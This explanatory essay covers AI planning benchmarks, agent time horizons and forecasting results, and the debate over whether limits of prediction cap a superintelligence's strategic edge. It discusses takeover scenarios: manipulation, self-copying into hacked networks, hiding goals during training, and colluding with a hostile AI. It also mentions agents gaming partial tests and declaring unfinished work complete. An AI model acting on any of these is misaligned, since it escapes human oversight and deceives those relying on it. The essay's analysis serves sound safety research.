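Planning researchers give a language model a description of the available actions, a starting state and a goal, and ask it for a complete plan. A separate program then checks every step. In tests by Valmeekam and colleagues in 2024, GPT-4 solved about a third of a set of short block-stacking problems. OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering, solved 98% of them. When the researchers replaced the familiar words with misleading ones, leaving the logic unchanged, o1-preview's success rate fell to 53%. It solved 24% of ordinary block-stacking problems that needed at least 20 steps.

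Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp tested harder problems a year later, in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*. They compared three language models with LAMA, a conventional planner that searches with heuristics, on 360 problems from domains in a recent international planning competition. GPT-5 solved 205 problems and LAMA 204. When meaningless names replaced the ordinary ones, LAMA did as well as before, since it never uses the meaning of a name. All the language models did worse, though the drop was smaller than in tests of earlier models. So GPT-5 depended partly, but not entirely, on familiar words. Newer models have since replaced all three, so these results are weak evidence about the limits of today's best systems.

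How a model chooses its steps may matter as much as its general ability. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* that ordinary step-by-step reasoning is a greedy policy, meaning it takes whichever next step looks best at the time. They prove that such a policy can be arbitrarily bad. Suppose one action scores 0.9 but leads to a dead end, while another scores 0.6 but leads to a reward of 100. The greedy policy takes the first action and earns nothing, however large the reward it misses.

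Beam search, which keeps the few best partial plans instead of only one, doesn't remove the problem. If it keeps five plans and six bad actions score above 0.6, it discards the best plan before reaching its reward. Simulating a single step would reveal the reward in this example. Wang and colleagues proved that in a class of environments, one step of lookahead finds the best plan while policies based only on such scores get no reward. Finding a reward further ahead would require a longer simulation.

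Their experiments used questions that a model answers by following links between facts, such as from a film to its director and then to the director's birthplace. The researchers always supplied links that included a correct route, and they used the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, with each method of choosing links. Greedy choice and beam search got much worse as the required route grew longer, while lookahead declined more slowly. The early choice caused most of this difference. The three methods did about equally well when the researchers forced a correct first step, and all three failed when the researchers forced a tempting wrong one.

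Wang and colleagues also built a planner called FLARE, which simulates possible futures to choose each action and then plans again, as in model predictive control. With FLARE, the small Llama model often did better than the much stronger GPT-4o did with step-by-step reasoning.

The theorem leaves open whether a language model can plan by reasoning in text, because it allows the score to ignore the future completely. If the score were a good estimate of long-term value, taking the highest-scoring action would work well, as it does for the chess network that plays without search. A model can also look ahead by writing out several possible plans, detecting that one fails and returning to an earlier choice. The experiments mainly used a small model from 2024, so they are better evidence of why greedy choice fails than of how often current models choose greedily.

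### Work without a clear test

Most of this evidence comes from tasks with exact goals and automatic checks. Reinforcement learning also works best on such tasks, so it is uncertain how well the results apply to ordinary work.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, present METR's evidence on tasks related to AI research, which METR says are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of judgment. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. However, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year ago were clearly below it.

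OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures agents' performance on the company's own research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks on inference software, which runs finished models. The kind of task therefore makes a large difference, apart from its length.

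The tasks AI systems can complete are much shorter when higher reliability is required. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons for real work at OpenAI and Google with estimates derived from METR's measurements. For the same models, the METR-based estimates are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google figure. Naam's figures imply real-work horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

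If the chance of failure per minute were constant, an agent with an 80% horizon of 12 minutes would complete only about 4% of three-hour tasks. OpenAI's agents complete nearly half of those lasting two to four hours, so something other than task length must cause much of the failure that keeps the 80% horizon short. Naam considers the objection that some of the tasks may be impossible. If 15% of requests were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. It is still risky to rely on agents with short horizons without checking their work, but the horizons may understate what agents can do when the task is feasible.

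Even the strongest public models can fall short of a good employee. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for employees.

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures a wider range of work. It consists of 240 real freelance projects in areas such as architecture, animation and data analysis, half of which took a professional more than about 11 hours. No program can grade this work, so human judges compare each result with the professional's and count it as a success if a reasonable client would find it at least as good. The best agent at the time succeeded at 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This is very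 fast progress, although the best model still fails at more than half of the projects.

### What helps agents recover

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of more than 1,500 papers on long tasks, describes agents that forget earlier decisions, drift from their goal or declare a half-finished job complete. Such agents may never try to correct these errors because they don't detect them.

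Asking a model to review its own reasoning does not reliably help. According to the survey, models need outside information, such as the result of running a program, to correct themselves reliably. Performance also depends on the software around the model, which controls what information it stores, when it repeats a failed step and which tests it runs. Better software can let the same model complete measurably longer tasks, so a success rate describes the whole system, not just the model.

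Outside checks can mislead an agent too. If a test covers only part of what the user wants, the agent can pass it without doing the job, and further rounds of correction may only make it better at passing the test. METR's review of apparent successes shows that this happens often enough to distort measurements of long tasks. According to the survey, a single verdict at the end also becomes less informative as tasks get longer, because it doesn't show which step went wrong. Researchers therefore increasingly check intermediate steps, but those checks depend on someone's judgment of what counts as progress.

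### Plans that take months

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still directed the agents, set the priorities and judged which results to pursue, so the agents were completing parts of longer plans that people had made.

If horizons kept doubling every 129 days from the Mythos Preview estimates, the 50% horizon would reach a month of full-time work (about 167 hours) around the middle of 2027, and the 80% horizon would reach it in spring 2028. But METR's tasks are self-contained, and the people who attempt them have little background knowledge, like a new employee or a freelancer. A month on such a task is very different from a month of running a business, in which other people change their minds and the results of a decision may take weeks to appear.

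Success in longer plans also depends on whether the agent can retry failed tasks. Suppose a year-long plan consists of twelve month-long tasks, all of which must succeed, and an agent completes each with probability 0.8. Its chance of completing the plan is 7%. If it could retry each failed task once, with the same probability of success, this would rise to 61%. A real plan may not leave time for retries, and they would help less if the agent consistently failed at certain tasks.

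An opponent makes average success rates much less informative. Suppose an agent handles 99 kinds of situation perfectly and always fails in one more. If all 100 are equally common, it succeeds 99% of the time. A competitor who discovers the weakness can deliberately create that situation, and the agent will fail every time. Voting among copies of the agent would not help, because every copy would make the same mistake. None of these benchmarks includes an opponent who looks for such weaknesses over several months.

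## Do the limits of prediction cap the advantage of a better planner?

A planner in competition with others only has to plan better than its rivals, even if it predicts the future poorly. But if everyone's forecasts fail beyond a certain point, a much more intelligent planner might gain little by trying to look further ahead. This matters in the debate about advanced AI because some people who fear that AI could take control from humanity expect it to do so through better long-term strategy.

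### The case for a cap

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman (2022) accept that AI will surpass people at software engineering, hacking and parts of science. They also accept, for the sake of argument, that someone could build an AI that makes plans lasting years. But they doubt that this AI would have a decisive advantage over people who use other AI systems as tools.

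They call a goal short-term if others can judge the result on its own merits, as with a piece of software. Designing a bridge counts as short-term too, because engineers can test the design before anyone builds it. Maximising a company's value over the next decade is a long-term goal, because nobody can assess the strategy with confidence until the company has carried it out. Long-term goals also tend to involve many other people, who are hard to predict.

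Their argument has four steps:

1. The further ahead a forecast looks, the more uncertain the outcome is, even for the best possible forecaster.
2. Beyond some horizon, the best forecast is no better than a simple rule, such as expecting average weather for the time of year.
3. Following a simple rule takes only limited skill, so extra intelligence adds little beyond that horizon.
4. An AI's advantage will therefore be greatest in short-term work, and people can get that work from AI tools.

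Barak and Edelman cite weather forecasts as an example and think economic forecasts behave similarly. They also cite advice from Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, to concentrate on questions of moderate difficulty. Extra effort adds little to a forecast if the question is very easy or nearly impossible.

Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive advised by AI and with AI engineers, and the other run entirely by AI. An AI adviser might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share, a rationale that people can understand and check. An AI chief executive might choose a strategy more like sacrificing a queen in chess, justified only by an enormous tree of moves and replies. They think the real world is too unpredictable for such strategies to help much, and that a sensible board wouldn't follow one blindly.

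### Doctors, politicians and chief executives

As evidence, Barak and Edelman use Swedish men's cognitive test scores from army entrance examinations, reported in a study by Dal Bó and colleagues. The average score is about 5, and the standard deviation is about 2.

| Occupation | Cognitive score | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 640 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 530 |
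| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 25 to 249 employees | 6.2 | 1,046 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 5.8 | 675 |

The politicians and chief executives in this table make the longest-term decisions and earn the most, but they score lower than the doctors, economists and lawyers. If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1% of scores, about 3 standard deviations above average. Heads of large firms score only about 0.85 standard deviations above average. Barak and Edelman find it implausible that firms are hiring the wrong people, given how much the firms pay.

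How people enter these occupations could explain much of the pattern. Medical schools choose students largely by academic results, which favours people who do well in tests. Firms also look for other qualities, and selecting for those lowers the average cognitive score, as a reader pointed out in the discussion of Barak and Edelman's essay.

Suppose that skill at running a large firm depends equally on four unrelated traits, one of which is cognitive ability. If firms hired only the most skilled 1% of candidates, their chief executives would average about 1.3 standard deviations above the mean in cognitive ability. If luck and connections accounted for half of the variation in what gets people hired, the average would fall to about 0.9, close to the Swedish figure for large firms. Cognitive ability would still matter a great deal in this example, since raising it by 3 standard deviations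 would move an otherwise average candidate from the 50th to the 93rd percentile in skill.

The table also shows a trend in the other direction, with chief executives of larger firms scoring higher. They presumably have to plan for more people and further ahead. The scores cover only the human range, so they can't show what a far more intelligent planner would gain. The Swedish data are therefore weak evidence for a cap.

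### Long chains of events

Heninger's analysis for AI Impacts uses chaos to reject one kind of story about superhuman planning. In the story, an AI confined to a computer says something that makes its operator use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person they meet. This starts a series of events that no human could follow, ending with factories that can kill everyone. To plan this, the AI would have to predict every event in the series, but at some point the series would pass through something chaotic. Heninger considers the story ridiculous for this reason, but adds that few people's worries about AI depend on it.

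Chaos might also make people harder to manipulate. An AI could try to simulate someone's brain, test thousands of messages on the simulation and send the one that worked best. If chaos in the brain makes an accurate simulation impossible, the AI would have to rely on rules of thumb about people, as human manipulators do. AI Impacts suggests that there may therefore be a fairly low limit on how persuasive an AI could be. It proposes checking this against the most effective brainwashing people have achieved, but hasn't done so.

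Barak and Edelman are also sceptical about manipulation, and argue that a person's greater intelligence is little help in getting a bone away from a dog. A reader replied that a person is clearly better at this than another dog would be, because a person can distract the dog or offer it something it wants more. Neither trick requires simulating the dog's brain. Chaos therefore limits precise, long-term control of someone much more than it limits ordinary persuasion.

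Heninger thinks chaos limits what an AI could do, but he disagrees with Barak and Edelman's conclusion. He thinks extra intelligence helps less as a system becomes less predictable, but the skill needed for the best possible performance doesn't necessarily fall.

To see how the benefit can fall, suppose two forecasters follow a chaotic system in which errors grow by a factor of about 2.7 per day. One starts with an error one-thousandth of the largest they can tolerate, and the other with one-millionth. On day 3 both forecasts are excellent. On day 10 the first is useless, while the second has an error only 2% of the tolerable size. By day 20 both are useless. The better forecaster has a large advantage on day 10 but hardly any on day 3 or day 20.

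Even when nobody can forecast particular events, it takes skill to find good rules of thumb and know when to use them. Suppose two companies want to build factories that will last 30 years. Neither can predict the year of the next flood, but one works out that the annual risk is 1% at one site and 3% at another. By choosing the safer site, that company raises its chance of avoiding floods for 30 years from 40% to 74%. Heninger concludes that Barak and Edelman's argument makes the likely gap between people and a superintelligence smaller, but doesn't show that it is close to zero.

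### Does the argument prove too much?

Critics of arguments from chaos reply that if chaos were enough to stop a superintelligence from achieving much, it should have stopped people too. Chaotic systems are common, planning requires prediction, and nobody can predict a chaotic system for long. Yet people have built cities and landed on the Moon by finding the regular parts of the world and controlling or avoiding much of the rest. A better planner could do the same. To show that it would have little advantage, one would have to show that people have already found nearly all the useful regularities, and this would also rule out most further human progress.

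This is a good reply to anyone who thinks chaos makes powerful planning impossible, but Barak and Edelman make a narrower claim. They can accept that people have much left to discover, because they expect people to discover it with AI tools. Similarly, Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence could find patterns in chaotic systems that people have missed, and that it could undoubtedly do far better than people at many tasks.

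Another objection from the discussion of Barak and Edelman's essay is that economies and technology have kept growing for a long time, instead of settling around an average as the weather does, so there may be room for better planning. Barak replied that a simple model can describe the predictable part of such a process, and that the rest is noise in the long run. He may be right about forecasting growth. But a planner may want to change the trend, for example by inventing a much cheaper battery, and a simple model of past growth isn't enough to work out how.

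The dispute therefore depends largely on how much useful predictability people have missed. It also depends on how well rivals can interfere with a planner, and on whether an AI needs long-term forecasts to pursue a long-term goal.

### How much have human forecasters missed?

Human forecasts of politics and economics seem to get much worse the further ahead people try to predict. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that the accuracy of experts in Tetlock's earlier research fell towards chance about five years ahead. This supports the idea that prediction has a horizon, but it can't show whether a better forecaster would have the same horizon or a later one.

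We can test this with AI forecasters. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of its professional forecasters with a team of the best AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score per question against the professionals, where zero would mean that the two teams did equally well.

| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
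|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The difference in summer 2026 was far too small to show which team was better. When Wilson ranked people and bots together, individual professionals still took the top four places, but only six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring.

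Other comparisons give similar results. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) revisits his argument from a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. By August 2026 he thought they were close. He cites a July announcement that AI agents had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, another test. He also notes that bots then held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines.

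These results show that AI has caught up with good human forecasters, but not how much better it can get. If people are already close to the limit of prediction, AI forecasters should soon level off slightly above the best people. People must have missed a lot if AI keeps improving well beyond that level. The change between spring and summer 2026 was too small to favour either possibility. The comparison is also weak evidence about long-term strategy, because every question in the summer round had to be settled in time for Wilson's results on 1 December.

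Markets provide a different kind of evidence, because their prices already reflect the forecasts of many people with money at stake. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, describes meeting the founder of a startup whose AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. At fair odds, the probability of doing this by luck is at most about 1 in 57,000. Another founder's company was beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on whether the market rose or fell.

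Such profits suggest that human traders had left predictable patterns unused. But an AI can also make money by reacting to news faster than people or by exploiting inconsistent prices, and neither requires seeing further ahead.

Some of the missed opportunities may be in strategy. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), Barak suggests that many large attacks, from Pearl Harbor to 11 September 2001, would not have happened if the attackers had been better at calculating the outcome, since the attacks usually failed to advance the attackers' aims. If so, better reasoning would have improved some very important long-term decisions, which fits poorly with the idea that extra intelligence adds little to strategy. However, avoiding a serious mistake may take much less foresight than devising a brilliant plan.

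### When rivals interfere

Feedback can keep a plan on course without long forecasts, but an opponent can try to take the feedback away. A company can hide its intentions from a competitor, and people who discover that an AI is working against them can cut off its access or shut it down. Even a delay can do serious damage. In the earlier example, where a quantity doubles at every step, getting measurements ten steps late lets it drift more than a thousand times as far from its target. An AI that tried to take control against organised opposition would therefore face a harder problem than one that only had to cope with nature.

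Barak and Edelman expect AI tools to strengthen a hostile AI's opponents. For example, people could use them to write far more software that is mathematically proven secure, which would also protect against human criminals. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* adds that the damage a hostile agent can do depends on its power relative to others. North Korea might have ruled the world if it had existed 200 years ago with its present weapons, but today other countries can contain it. Similarly, Barak argues that humanity could survive a hostile superintelligence as long as the AI systems on its side were stronger overall.

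This defence works only if those systems are on humanity's side. A reader of the 2022 essay objected that AI trained only on short tasks might still acquire long-term goals. An AI with almost any long-term goal would have a reason to do well in training, because good results would keep training from changing the goal. Systems with such goals might help a hostile AI, or hide evidence from the people relying on them.

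Barak and Edelman think that a long-term goal would emerge consistently only if it were linked to what training rewards. Their example is GPT-3, a language model from 2020 that was rewarded in training for predicting the next word of human text. If it had been maximising its success at this over a whole passage of its own writing, it could have repeated "blah" forever, because every word after the first few would be easy to predict. It didn't, which shows that a short-term reward doesn't automatically produce a long-term goal. But GPT-3 was much less capable than current models and probably couldn't have hidden a goal from its developers.

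Barak's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes more recent evidence as encouraging. Models have not shown very significant scheming or collusion, so developers can use some models to monitor others. But Barak warns that if models started scheming, it would be hard even to measure whether they shared their developers' aims. The case for relying on AI tools could therefore weaken quickly.

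### Can short steps add up to a strategy?

An AI might gain a long-term advantage without a long-term forecast. One reader suggested that a superintelligence with no special talent for long plans would make short ones, such as breaking into computer networks and running copies of itself there. Each step would give it more resources for the next, and it could decide later what to do with them.

Small advantages can also accumulate without any hostile act. Suppose two firms start out equally productive and never plan more than a week ahead, but one improves its productivity by 0.2% more than the other each week. After five years it will be 68% more productive, if the slower firm can't copy its improvements.

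A planner that greedily chooses each short step can reach a dead end. Money and computing power are reasonable targets even when the distant future is unclear, because they help with almost any goal. But if an AI pursued them openly, its rivals would have time to notice and respond.

Barak and Edelman's definition of a long-term strategy excludes most of this. They contrast such a strategy with a series of steps that each make measurable progress, and they already expect AI to be very good at those steps. So they could accept that an AI might gain a great deal of power through such steps, and reply that people with the same tools could too.

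The reply depends on whether having people in charge slows a team down. Barak and Edelman note that teams of people and chess programs used to beat programs playing alone, but no major tournament for such teams seems to have been held since AlphaZero, presumably because the human players had nothing left to contribute. Chess is short-term by their definition, so this may not apply to running a company. People may also win trust more easily, since investors and governments might prefer to deal with a firm that people control. But if a human chief executive approves every recommendation because the AI is usually right, the two firms in their thought experiment may differ little.

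### What has changed since 2022

Barak and Edelman were right that AI would become very useful for work that others can check. People still direct AI agents and judge their results, much as in the firm with a human chief executive, but this may only reflect AI's current limits.

Progress on longer tasks gives less support to another part of Barak and Edelman's essay. In 2022, reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games and other simple settings, and they argued that it would struggle with long tasks. If every step can lead to a dead end, a system rarely reaches the reward, so it has little to learn from. With a 1% risk per step, it would complete a 500-step task less than 1% of the time. But if it first learns from shorter tasks and reduces the risk to 0.1%, it will succeed 61% of the time, often enough to learn from. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language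 models as agents, and the length of the tasks they can complete has grown quickly. Most of these tasks have clear tests of success, though, so they are still short-term by Barak and Edelman's definition.

In January 2025, Barak predicted that AI would reach roughly human-level general ability within two to four years and become superhuman in a growing number of areas over a similar period. In March 2026, he wrote that capabilities were still improving exponentially and that AI might be starting to speed up its own development. Neither post repeats or withdraws the argument about long-term planning. In the 2025 post, he instead bases his case for human survival on the balance of power between AI systems, which would matter even if AI were far better than people at strategy. A note on the original essay says that its views were closer to Barak's than to Edelman's, so Edelman may have been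 less committed to the argument from the start.
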